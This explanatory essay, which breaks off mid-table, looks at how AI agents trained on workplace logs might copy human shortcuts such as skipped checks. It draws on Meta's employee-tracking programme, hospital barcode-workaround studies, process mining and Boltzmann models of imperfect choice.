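# What agents learn when they imitate workplace logs full of human shortcuts

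## How recordings of work become training data for agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as opening files, filling in forms and sending messages. One way to train an agent for office work is to record people doing the work and have the agent imitate them. A trace is the recorded sequence of steps someone took to do one piece of work. A log is a collection of traces, and the demonstrators are the people whose behaviour it contains. But people often depart from their employer's procedures. They skip checks, paste in last month's text and approve things they have not read, so the log contains these shortcuts along with the good work.

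Suppose a clerk must open the purchase order, which states what the company agreed to buy and at what price, before approving a supplier's invoice. This takes 4 minutes. In a log of 1,000 invoices, the clerk approved 700 without opening the order. That figure is invented, but field studies do find that skipped steps are common.

Whether an agent trained on this log should open the order every time depends on what the check is for, and on whether something else served that purpose when the clerk skipped it. The rule requires the check every time. The clerk skipped it to save 4 minutes, but an agent can probably open a document in seconds, so saving time is hardly a reason for it to do the same. Still, rules can become outdated, and perhaps the check catches nothing when the invoice is for the same printer paper as every month.

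An agent trained on the clerk's log might skip opening the purchase order 70% of the time, as the clerk did. It might skip it every time, because skipping is the more common choice in the log. Or it might always open the order, if training has somehow given it the aim of paying only for what the company bought.

### Why a step can be missing

Suppose a trace contains "invoice opened" followed directly by "invoice approved". At least four different things could have happened.

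- The clerk meant to open the order and forgot, perhaps after an interruption. This is a slip.
- The clerk had the same order open ten minutes earlier, for another delivery, and remembers the price. This is an expert's harmless abbreviation.
- The order system was down, so the clerk phoned the purchasing department and confirmed the price that way. This is a workaround that serves the purpose of the check.
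- The clerk wanted to clear the queue before lunch and approved the invoice unread. This is a shortcut that defeats the purpose.

A shortcut leaves out, fakes or replaces a required step to save time or effort. By this definition, the expert's abbreviation is also a shortcut, though a harmless one. A workaround departs from procedure to get past an obstacle, and many workarounds are bad. For example, a clerk who types a made-up order number to get past a compulsory field also defeats the check.

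Ideally, an agent would copy neither the slip nor the unread approval. It would copy the phone call, but the log doesn't include it. The expert's skipped step is harder to handle. The clerk could safely approve the order without opening it because the clerk remembered what was in it. An agent that skips the same step without that memory doesn't know what it is approving, so a habit that was harmless in a person can become harmful in the agent, even though nobody did anything wrong.

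### What the recordings contain

How many of these cases an engineer could tell apart afterwards depends on the kind of recording.

The cheapest kind of recording is the event log that business software already keeps, which lists the invoice, action, user and time. It can cover every employee and go back years. It leaves out whatever happened between two entries, so all four cases above look the same in it, apart from hints in the timing. It can also make work look more careful than it was, because an order that somebody opened for two seconds and closed again still counts as opened.

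Screen and keystroke capture adds mouse movements, typing and images of the display. If the recording goes back far enough, an engineer could find the error message from the broken order system or the clerk's earlier look at the same order. The recording still leaves out the phone call and doesn't directly show whether the clerk read what was on the screen. Taivo Pungas, chief technology officer of the software company Pactum, says in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* that workers who fear replacement tend to underestimate how much of their job happens away from the computer.

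Written decisions are another kind of record. They are the finished products of work, such as approval notes, reports and spreadsheets. According to RTÉ, OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload real documents, slide decks, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. These files contain the result but few of the steps that led to it. If an approval note says "checked against purchase order", a reader can't tell from that sentence whether the clerk checked or just pasted it from last week's note.

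Companies have started making their own step-by-step recordings of work partly because such recordings, unlike documents, are scarce. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a 2024 interview in which Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads Meta's superintelligence team, complained that no "pool of really valuable agent data" was already available.

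### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing recording software on their work computers. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen for context. Reuters reported this from internal memos, in an article that Allwork.Space ran as *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Meta said its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and key combinations, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

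Skipped checks would hardly matter if Meta only wanted to teach a model to use menus, since it could learn that from a clerk who never opens a purchase order. But the recordings held much more than menu use. A second Reuters report, Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), put the number of tracked apps and websites above 200. It also described an employee's analysis of the tool's log files, according to which MCI had access to code changes, the addresses of visited web pages and whatever people copied and pasted. The employee concluded that such data could teach an AI to choose the right menu entry, put the result in the right document and work out "what to do next". A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their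 screens.

This disagreement matters a lot for the invoice log, because a model that learns what to click next copies the clerk's habit of clicking "approve", while one that learns only how to click copies very little of the clerk's judgement.

Meta's wider plans point towards the second kind. A day before the announcement, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had written to staff about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Allwork.Space reported that the aim was "a closed loop" in which agents would improve by learning where people had felt the need to intervene. Meta confirmed that MCI data would be one of the inputs to this effort. The problem of unread approvals can arise in this loop too. If a reviewer approves an agent's mistake without looking, there is no intervention to learn from, and training that treats a lack of intervention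 as approval will count the mistake as good work.

Employees objected, mostly over privacy and jobs. When asked, Bosworth said staff could not opt out on a company laptop, according to Platformer. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and that some feared they were training their own replacements. In June Meta loosened the programme slightly, adding a button that paused the tracker for 30 minutes and letting some staff request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

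Disputes like this also change what ends up in the data. People pause a recorder during sensitive work, which is plausibly where skipped checks do the most harm. LeadDev quotes one critic who expected staff to move most of their real computer use to other devices. If a company asks for volunteers instead, it records only the habits of people willing to volunteer. Some countries' laws further limit whose work can be recorded. Heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training* cites legal scholars and rules to report that Italy forbids this kind of logging, Germany permits keystroke recording only in exceptional cases, and US federal law sets no limit. Meta also told staff that it would separate the recordings from information identifying the employee. That may be a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder to give a careful clerk's recordings more weight than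 a hurried one's when training a model.

Meta paused the programme on 22 June after an employee filed a high-priority security report because recorded data, including private conversations and performance information, was open to staff across the company. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) carries Meta's statement that it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. In mid-September MCI was still suspended, though not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), whose dated timeline appeared at the end of October, found no later change.

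It is unclear whether any model was trained on the recordings. Business Standard noted that Meta has not explained how it used them, and Token Runner found that the published accounts contradict each other. MCI is therefore good evidence of what a large company wants to collect, but it provides no evidence of what an agent learns from that data.

### What training does with a trace

Training turns a log into a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers have three main ways to do this, and the choice strongly affects what the agent learns from the clerk's missing step.

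The most direct method is behaviour cloning. Developers cut each trace into pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took next, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. Suppose that, with an invoice on the screen, the clerk chose "approve" 700 times and "open the order" 300 times. A model that predicts well will give "approve" a probability of about 0.7, with a higher or lower figure for particular invoices if their details help predict what the clerk did. The procedure doesn't measure whether the invoice was correct, so the model gets credit for matching the clerk even when the clerk made a mistake.

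Inverse reinforcement learning starts by inferring a reward function, a numerical statement of what a person or agent is trying to achieve. Here it might subtract points for every minute spent and many more for paying a wrong invoice. Developers look for the numbers that best explain the clerk's choices, then train an agent to score well on them. The result depends on what they assume about the clerk. If the clerk always chose well, the 700 skips mean that the check was not worth 4 minutes in those cases, but if the clerk habitually rushed, the same skips fit a check that was well worth doing. (The usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people pick better actions more often and make random mistakes.) One advantage over cloning is that the agent can pursue the clerk's aims under its own time constraints. If the inferred reward puts some weight on avoiding wrong payments, an agent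 that can open an order in two seconds has a reason to open it where a clerk facing 4 minutes did not.

A third approach turns the traces into written instructions. A person or a language model reads many traces and describes how the job is done, and the agent receives this text when it starts work. The text might include the line "For regular suppliers, approve without opening the order". An accountant can read that line and delete it, which nobody can do with a probability encoded in a neural network. But the text can also turn a lapse into a rule, so that the agent is instructed to do what a tired clerk did out of habit in 700 cases.

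Only inverse reinforcement learning is designed to infer a goal. Whether a cloned policy has learned an objective has to be judged by how the agent behaves in cases where the log gives no guidance. For example, the agent might receive an invoice for ten times the usual amount, of a kind no clerk in the log ever handled. If it approves such invoices at the usual rate, it has learned little more than the clerks' habit of approving. If it opens the purchase order, and keeps acting sensibly across many other unfamiliar cases, it is fair to say that it aims to catch wrong invoices. Even then, the aim may not have come from the log, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about purchase orders before it is trained on any traces, and may have learned what purchase orders are for from that text.

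Written instructions can state the objective, such as "make sure the company pays only for what it ordered". But the traces contain only steps, so whoever wrote the instructions supplied the purpose from general knowledge or by guessing.

### Reproduce, filter, amplify

An agent trained by any of the three routes can make the demonstrators' errors more often than they did, or less often. We can tell which by comparing how often the demonstrators and the trained policy commit the error on the same kind of cases. The policy reproduces the error if the two rates are equal, filters it if its rate is lower, and amplifies it if its rate is higher. For now, we can treat every skipped check as an error. The clerk skips the check on 70% of the orders, so an agent that also skips 70% reproduces the clerk's error, one that skips 10% filters it, and one that skips all of them amplifies it.

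The definition specifies "the same kind of cases" because an agent can match the clerk's overall rate of skipped checks without reproducing the clerk's behavior. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 invoices come from regular suppliers and 200 from new ones, and the clerk skipped checking the order for 80% of the regular suppliers' invoices (640) and 30% of the new suppliers' (60). An agent that skips 70% in both groups has the same overall rate as the clerk. But it skips the check on 140 invoices from new suppliers, more than double the clerk's 60, and those are presumably the invoices that most need checking.

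Someone also has to decide what counts as an error, because a check that is missing from the recording may still have happened. Suppose the recording shows a clerk skipping the price check in 700 of 1,000 cases, but in 500 of those the clerk checked the price from memory or by phone. The clerk then approved without any check in 200 cases, or 20%. An agent that copies the recorded clicks exactly, but can't remember the order or make a phone call, approves without any check in all 700 cases, or 70%, which is more than three times the clerk's rate.

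## Field studies of shortcuts at work and the logs they leave

Finding out how often people skip a check, rather than how often the log lacks a record of it, requires watching them work. Researchers have done this in detail in hospitals that use barcodes when giving patients medicines. Like a clerk working through invoices, a nurse on a medication round handles one case after another and must do a check each time, which software records, though the two jobs are otherwise not much alike.

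### What observers saw on hospital wards

In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. The nurse then gives the medicine and records that the patient has taken it. If a barcode won't scan, or the nurse disagrees with an alert, the nurse can override the system and enter a reason.

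*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes how staff at five US hospitals departed from this procedure. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records. They found 15 types of workaround, a word that they and the other hospital researchers use for almost any departure from the rules, including shortcuts that only save time. In seven types, staff leave out a step, such as scanning the patient or having a second nurse confirm a high-risk drug. In one, they do steps in the wrong order, recording the dose as taken before the patient takes it. In the other seven, they change or add a step, for example by carrying several patients' medicines at once or muting the alarm.

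The team also listed 31 probable causes, sorted into problems with the technology, the task, the organisation, the patient and the surroundings. Batteries died, carts didn't fit through doors, and patients chewed their wristbands or were asleep. Some barcodes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. The team linked a single workaround, giving a medicine without scanning it, to 19 of the 31 causes, compared with the four explanations listed earlier for a clerk's missing step.

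*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch study that measured how often nurses used these workarounds, which Koppel and colleagues had not done. The study took place in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their rounds, and the nurses believed the students were there to monitor how the medicine distribution system performed. After each round, the student checked notes of the nurse's actions against the prescriptions and the ward's written procedures.

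In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) report that the students recorded 5,793 medication administrations by 272 nurses. The nurse used at least one workaround in 3,633 of them (62.7%). The most common kind, at 36% of the 3,633, was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Another 28% involved scanning the patient, for example, when the patient had no wristband.

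Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) found in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround as when they didn't (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). This doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors. A rushed nurse may both skip the scan and forget a dose, and 78% of the errors were missed doses. The team's published plan was to adjust for factors such as the ward, the time of day and the type of drug, but it didn't list the number of patients per nurse.

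Most skipped scans probably do no harm, which may help explain why the habit lasts. At four of the hospitals Koppel studied, alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing 23,828 times in a year, or nearly four times per 1,000 scans of a medicine or patient. At that rate, a nurse who skipped 1,000 scans would miss about four warnings worth acting on and see nothing go wrong with the rest.

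### Why nurses say they do it

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, asked nurses why they took shortcuts and how they felt about it. A researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals, and the team interviewed 46 people. The fieldwork appears to be more than a decade old. The hospitals used electronic medication records rather than barcode scanning, but the conflicts between rules and work are similar.

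The nurses said they departed from procedure to save time, protect patients, adapt care to each patient and support their colleagues. Some left the computer trolley outside an infectious patient's room because wheeling it in could spread the infection. One nurse said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, as the rules required, "the patients would die from not getting their medications". The same nurse said a second nurse always came along for the most dangerous medicines. This shortcut partly follows the purpose of the check, since the nurse skips it where it seems to matter least.

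Other shortcuts protected the nurse's reputation more than the patient. One hospital's software displayed a warning, visible to colleagues, beside the name of any patient whose medicine was overdue, and nurses worried about looking lazy or unable to cope. Some marked late medicines as "delayed", which removed the warning without getting the medicine to the patient any sooner.

A company may not learn which steps its staff skip by asking them. One nurse told the interviewer that they never used workarounds, although the researcher had seen them do so, and then agreed in a group discussion that workarounds were a normal part of the job. Nurses also feared that the hospital would blame them if something went wrong. Employees who know their employer is recording them to train an AI have similar reasons to be careful about what they admit.

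### How a false record arises

Some nurses in Koppel's study printed extra copies of a patient's barcode and stuck them to carts, doorjambs or the scanner itself. Some wore several patients' codes on a sleeve. This saved them from walking to the bedside or waking the patient.

The copy on the cart has the same number as the patient's wristband, so when the nurse scans it, the software finds the patient, compares the medicine with the order, and records a correct match. A careful nurse would have left the same log entry. If the nurse then gives the tablets to the person in the next bed, a mistake the wristband scan is meant to catch, the log still names the intended patient.

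Both Koppel's and Debono's teams describe other acts that leave misleading records:

| What the nurse did | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's barcode on a cart | Patient identified |
| Scanned one packet several times instead of each packet once | Every packet checked |
| Gave 4 mg from a 10 mg syringe of morphine, as ordered, but recorded the full syringe | 10 mg given |
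| Gave a medicine early and signed for it later | Medicine given on schedule |
| Signed as a witness without going to the bedside | Two nurses present |
| Found a torn barcode, overrode the scan and said why | A missing scan |

The nurse in the last row was open about the problem and is the only one whose record looks irregular. An engineer who cleaned a training log by deleting every trace with a missing step would delete this nurse's trace and keep the other five.

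Some procedures require a record that would look false elsewhere. According to the Dutch protocol, some hospitals attached the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients to the medication cart, so scanning a barcode on the cart was correct for those patients. If a patient was asleep, one hospital's instructions were to leave the medicine at the bedside, register it as given and check at 2 a.m. whether the patient had taken it. Nobody could tell from the log alone whether such an entry was a workaround.

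Override records include reasons, but not very informative ones. In the month that Koppel's team analysed, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines, which came to 31,772 overrides with a classifiable reason. In 24,620 entries, the nurse reported that the barcode wouldn't scan, without specifying whether the problem was the label, the scanner or something else. The researchers attributed most workarounds to nurses trying to save time, yet only 47 override entries, counting both medicines and patients, fell under the heading that scanning was slower or harder than other methods. They listed no overrides under short staffing, though nurses had given it as a reason in interviews.

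Many of the reported scanning failures were surely real. But "barcode won't scan" is also a safe reason to record when someone skipped the scan for lack of time, and a model trained on these entries would learn that faulty equipment explains most skipped scans. Clerks' approval notes could mislead a model in the same way.

### Searching logs for shortcuts

Analysts who have only the log use process mining, a set of methods for reconstructing how people did a job from the events recorded. The standard method, conformance checking, compares each trace with a model of the prescribed process. If the model for invoices is "receive, open order, approve, pay" and a trace contains "receive, approve, pay", the software lines up the two sequences and reports that "open order" is missing. In *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Grohs, Rebmann and Rehse (2025)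 distinguish five such deviations, in which a step or run of steps is inserted, skipped, repeated, replaced or swapped with another.

This only works if the company has written down how the job should be done, in enough detail for a computer to compare. Often no such description exists, or it is out of date. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, a 2023 case study of a medium-sized company, warns that smaller firms often lack a prescribed process and that the entries in their systems can be ambiguous.

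Without a prescribed process, software can look for statistically rare traces, but this can go badly wrong when the shortcut is the usual way of working. In the invoice log, the clerk skipped the purchase order 700 times out of 1,000, so the rare traces are the 300 in which the clerk did the job properly. Grohs and his co-authors recognise that rare behaviour is not necessarily bad. Their method gives a language model examples of good and bad traces from other processes, and it outperformed models specially trained for the task. But it also shows the model the most frequent traces in the log as a reference for desired behaviour, and in the clerk's log those would include the shortcut.

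Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues at Utrecht University built a tool specifically for detecting workarounds. *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview* describes 22 patterns that may indicate one. They concern the order of steps (such as a missing or repeated activity), timing, the data people entered, or who carried out a step. An approval two seconds after an invoice arrived, for example, would be suspicious even if every required step were present. The software picks out unusual traces, and an analyst then asks people who know the work what happened.

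When the group tried three of the patterns on hospital data, two revealed actual workarounds. In a later test on two departments of a Dutch university hospital, analysts who knew little about the work beforehand found 11 types of workaround, which they confirmed with hospital experts. In *Forging the LongSWORD*, Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024) then adapted the method to two industrial companies and added two patterns that compare several cases with one another. This suggests that the approach isn't limited to hospitals, which is encouraging for office logs. These results show that the software can help people find real workarounds, but not what share of them it finds. The patterns could all miss the barcode on the cart, because the entry has the right steps and data, and perhaps plausible timing too.

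Analysts can also start from results by using deviance mining, in which somebody labels each trace as normal or deviant and software looks for the steps that distinguish the two groups. In *Business Process Deviance Mining* (2016), Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues compared several methods and found that counting how often each activity occurs works nearly as well as searching for complicated sequences. For shortcuts, the label probably matters more than the method. In two hospital logs and one insurance log, a case counted as deviant if it took too long. If a company labelled its invoices that way, skipping the purchase order would help a trace count as normal, and training an agent on the "normal" traces would favour the shortcut.

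### Deciding whether a deviation is bad

Finding a deviation doesn't show whether an agent should copy it. In an earlier review of the nursing research, *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013), Debono and other researchers sometimes had to check the reported cause of an act to decide whether it was a workaround, and a log rarely includes that cause.

Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, offer analysts a fixed order of questions, which they developed from 32 earlier papers, six interviews with practitioners and a discussion with three researchers:

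1. Is the log wrong, so that the deviation never happened?
2. Is the prescribed process wrong or outdated?
3. Is this a justified exception? A tax payment, for example, has no purchase order to open.
4. If it is a real deviation, does it help or harm the company, taking into account rules, results, cost, time, quality and how predictable the work remains?
5. Would doing something about it be worth the cost?

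An analyst stops as soon as an answer settles the matter. The framework has seven possible verdicts: a false alarm from the log, a false alarm from the model, an exception, or a deviation that is neutral, positive, negative or not worth acting on. Eight experienced practitioners tried the framework on invented cases and found it useful, but the researchers did not test whether it led the practitioners to correct verdicts.

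The framework is meant to help managers decide what to fix, so its advice would need changing for training data. Under the framework, analysts should filter out justified exceptions because these need no action. But an agent needs to learn from those cases, or it may refuse to pay a tax bill because it can't find a purchase order. Analysts should also ignore a harmful habit if changing it would cost more than it saves. For training data, though, deleting 500 clerks' bad traces could be cheap even if retraining the clerks would be too expensive.

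The framework also leaves out people's intentions, on the grounds that a well-meant act can still have bad results. That is reasonable for judging an act's effects, but an engineer who wants an agent to learn what the clerks were trying to achieve needs to know their intentions, which neither the log nor the framework provides.

### Observation compared with logs

Observers see acts that never reach the computer, but they see few of them. Koppel's team made 62 structured observations, while one month of logs from four hospitals covered 307,698 administrations. Koppel and colleagues also expected nurses to follow the rules more closely when they knew someone was watching, so an observed rate of shortcuts is probably too low, if anything. The Dutch students' cover story should have reduced this effect.

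Logs cover every shift, and workers don't change their habits for a log they have stopped thinking about. But logs contributed evidence for only three of Koppel's 15 types: not scanning the patient, not scanning the medicine, and recording a full dose after giving part of one. For the other 12, the researchers needed to watch or talk to people.

The American logs recorded an override for 10.3% of medicines, and the Dutch students saw a workaround in 62.7% of administrations. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of workarounds that logs miss, because they come from different countries, years and software, and an override is not the same thing as a workaround. Koppel and colleagues did not estimate how many records that look correct are false, which is what an AI developer would most want to know. A company could estimate this for its own work by having an observer sit with a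 small sample of clerks while the recorder runs, then checking each trace against what the observer saw.

Office recordings may capture shortcuts somewhat better than hospital logs, since more of the work happens on a screen. But a recording can show that a clerk opened a purchase order without showing whether the clerk read it, just as a hospital log shows that a barcode was scanned but not that it was on the cart.

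### What matters for training

How common a shortcut is affects whether a trained policy repeats it. A policy that favours the most common action is much more likely to repeat a shortcut taken 70% of the time than one taken 30% of the time. The Dutch figure of 62.7% combines many different acts. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, occurred in about 23% of all administrations. Most administrations departed from the rules in some way, but no single kind of departure was the majority choice overall. One kind could still have been the usual choice on particular wards or shifts.

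It also matters whether colleagues share the shortcut. If one clerk in ten skips the purchase order, the log still shows the other nine doing it properly, but if all ten skip it for the same kind of invoice, the log contains no such examples. The Dutch study found no significant difference between nurses with more than two years' experience, who used workarounds in 63% of their administrations, and newer nurses, who used them in 60%. Debono and colleagues found that nurses who moved between wards adopted each ward's habits.

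van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, seem at first to contradict this. They followed ten healthcare workarounds through several years of records — some stayed stable while others changed suddenly or gradually — and concluded that workers seem to adopt them out of individual need, rather than copying a colleague who discovered one.

People can arrive at the same shortcut independently. If the order system is slow for everyone, ten clerks may each decide to stop opening it, and their combined log looks the same as if they had copied one another.

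Shortcuts may also depend on conditions that appear in the model's input. On Dutch wards, nurses used workarounds in 45% of administrations when they had five or fewer patients each and in 85% when they had six or more. The adjusted odds were 5.6 times as high on the busier wards. Workarounds were also more common on evening rounds than on morning rounds (94% against 54%), with adjusted odds 3.6 times as high. Some of the staffing effect may reflect differences between hospitals, because the average number of patients per nurse ranged from four to seven across the four hospitals and each used different software. The analysis allowed for differences between wards, which should reduce this problem.

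Almost all logs include the time of day, but staffing levels are usually kept in a separate system. A model can learn that people skip checks when they are busy if its training data include staffing levels. Otherwise, skips that follow workload closely will look partly random. For an invoice agent, the obvious measure of workload is the number of invoices waiting. An agent that handles a whole company's invoices might always have a long queue, so it could skip the check on nearly all of them, even though opening each order would take it only a few seconds.

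## Mathematical models of a person who chooses imperfectly

Inverse reinforcement learning might produce an agent that opens every order no matter how long its queue is. But some of the clerks' choices were mistakes, so to infer the clerks' aims from them, developers need a mathematical model of how people choose imperfectly. Most developers start from the same formula, which treats a common shortcut as a sign of what people want.

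### The Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model takes its name from a similar formula in physics:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Here s is the situation, such as an invoice from a regular supplier on the clerk's screen, and a is an action the clerk could take, such as approving it. P(a|s) is the probability that the clerk takes that action in that situation, and Q(s,a) is the value of the action to the clerk, including its later consequences. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each action is the right-hand side for that action divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available actions.

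The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the clerk picks the better action. At β = 0 the clerk chooses at random, and as β grows the clerk comes closer to always taking the best action. Suppose opening the order is worth one minute more than skipping it. A clerk with β = 1 is 2.7 times as likely to open it as to skip it, and a clerk with β = 0.25 is only 1.3 times as likely.

### What the model infers from the invoice log

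We can measure the value of each choice in minutes of the clerk's time. Opening the order takes 4 minutes and is worth V minutes because it sometimes prevents a wrong payment, so its net value is V − 4. The value of skipping it is 0. According to the formula, the clerk's odds of skipping are exp(β(4 − V)).

The clerk skipped 70% of the checks, so the odds were 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Taking logarithms gives

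β(4 − V) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

V is about 3.2 minutes if β = 1 and about 0.6 minutes if β = 0.25. The value is lower for the less reliable clerk (β = 0.25) because someone who chooses fairly randomly would skip this often only if skipping were much better.

Developers could estimate β if some checks took longer than others. For example, if the clerk skipped 70% of the orders that took 4 minutes to open but only 50% of those that took 2 minutes, the model would give V = 2 and β ≈ 0.42. This assumes that the value of the check and the clerk's reliability were the same in both groups.

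But no positive β makes the check worth its cost. When the clerk skips more than half the checks, the right-hand side of the equation is positive, so 4 − V must be positive too, and V must be below 4. The exponential formula isn't needed for this result. Under any rule that has people choose the better of two actions more often, a step they usually skip must be worth less than it costs. The model therefore cannot represent a clerk who usually gets this decision wrong.

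How much harm this does depends on how long the check takes the agent. An agent that can open an order in two seconds, or 0.03 minutes, should open every one whether V is 3.2 or 0.6. But if the clerk had skipped 99% of the checks, the model with β = 1 would give V ≈ −0.6, meaning that the check does harm. An agent with that reward function would leave the order closed even if opening it took no time.

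### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If a clerk skips a check seven times for every three times they open the order, adding the option of phoning the purchasing department may make both less common, but under Luce's proposal the ratio stays at seven to three.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows how this leads to the exponential if the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values and better actions are more likely. Suppose opening the order is one minute better than phoning, and phoning is two minutes better than skipping, so opening is three minutes better than skipping. The odds of opening over phoning, multiplied by the odds of phoning over skipping, must equal the odds of opening over skipping. The odds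 for a three-minute difference are therefore the odds for one minute times the odds for two. Only an exponential function turns sums into products, and β is the one number left to choose. The argument needs at least three actions.

Economists call this rule the multinomial logit model (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*).

### From choices to a reward function

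*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses the formula to infer aims from actions. Developers first list possible reward functions and rate how plausible each one is. Then, for every recorded action, they multiply each reward function's plausibility by the probability the Boltzmann model gives that action under that function.

Suppose β = 1 and the check is worth either 3 or 10 minutes. A clerk would skip it 73% of the time if it were worth 3 minutes and 0.25% of the time if it were worth 10, so a single skip multiplies the odds in favor of the lower value by about 300. An opened order shifts the odds back toward the higher value by a factor of less than 4. With β = 0.25, a skip would multiply the odds in favor of the lower value by only about 3. Ramachandran and Amir call this parameter α and accordingly describe it as the developer's degree of confidence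 in the demonstrator.

Many aims can explain the same behaviour, so inferring a person's aims from their behaviour gives a probability for each possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent does best on average by acting on the mean of these reward functions. For example, if a check is equally likely to be worth 1 minute or 9, the agent should act as if it were worth 5.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential formula by a different argument and applied it to whole sequences of actions. They used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average counts matched the drivers'. Many distributions meet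 this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the counts require. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is a weighted sum of its counts.

On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model based on travel time alone. The data records people at work, so it is closer to a company's logs than most data in this field. But predicting a driver's routes well doesn't show that the routes served the passenger. If some drivers had taken detours to raise the fare, the model would have treated the detours as a preference for those roads.

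### Why it became the default

Pitis calls the formula "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning, and *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls it the most popular model for inferring rewards. The formula has a single parameter for all human error. It gives every action a nonzero probability, so one slip by the clerk can't rule out the correct reward function. When people are close to optimal, it can also predict their behavior in new settings from little data. Ramachandran and Amir used their version because it was "easy to reason with".

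*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Luce's axiom, maximum entropy and the effort of thinking as separate theoretical justifications for the same formula, but argues that random error can't explain all the ways people fail to act optimally.

The formula also assumes that people know the exact value of every action, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Our clerk would know what each check was worth and still sometimes pick the worse option. This assumption doesn't fit a new clerk who is still learning which invoices need care.

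### The problem of duplicate options

Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness with options that are nearly the same. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) mentions a 1960 example by the economist Gérard Debreu in which the axiom doesn't apply.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with online volunteers who chose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. The researchers then showed other volunteers the same map with two more routes on the right, much like the first. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, since the left route was now one of four good options. The actual share was 41%. The team's own model gives a route less weight the more similar routes there are. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the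 result, though only 37 people took part in this half of the study.

Software offers many ways to do nearly the same thing. Suppose a clerk can approve an invoice unread from the list, from the invoice page, with a keyboard shortcut or as part of a batch, and an engineer enters these as four separate actions. If the clerk uses them equally, each accounts for 17.5% of cases, and opening the order, at 30%, becomes the most common single action. With β = 1, the model now gives V ≈ 4.5, which implies that the check is worth doing, even though the clerk's behavior hasn't changed. The result about majorities therefore depends on which recorded actions someone has decided to count as the same choice, and actions in screen recordings can be grouped in many ways.

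Modeling whole sequences instead of single steps causes a similar problem. If there is one way to proceed after skipping the order and three equally good ways after opening it, a model of single steps can give skipping a probability of one half, while a model of whole sequences gives it one quarter. Ziebart and colleagues preferred whole sequences because equally good sequences then get equal probability, but this also makes the probability of a choice depend on how many sequences follow it.

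### Other explanations for the same clerk

The clerk may have skipped the check for a reason that the Boltzmann model leaves out, even if the two options are listed correctly. The table shows the value of the check under each explanation, using the same 70% skip rate and β = 1. The last column assumes that an agent can't read the order itself and would need 5 minutes of a colleague's time.

| Explanation | Value of the check (minutes) | Worth 5 minutes of a colleague's time? |
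|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 3.2 | No |
| A habit of approving | 5.3 | Yes |
| A bonus for speed | 6.2 | Yes |
| Short-sightedness | 12.6 | Yes |
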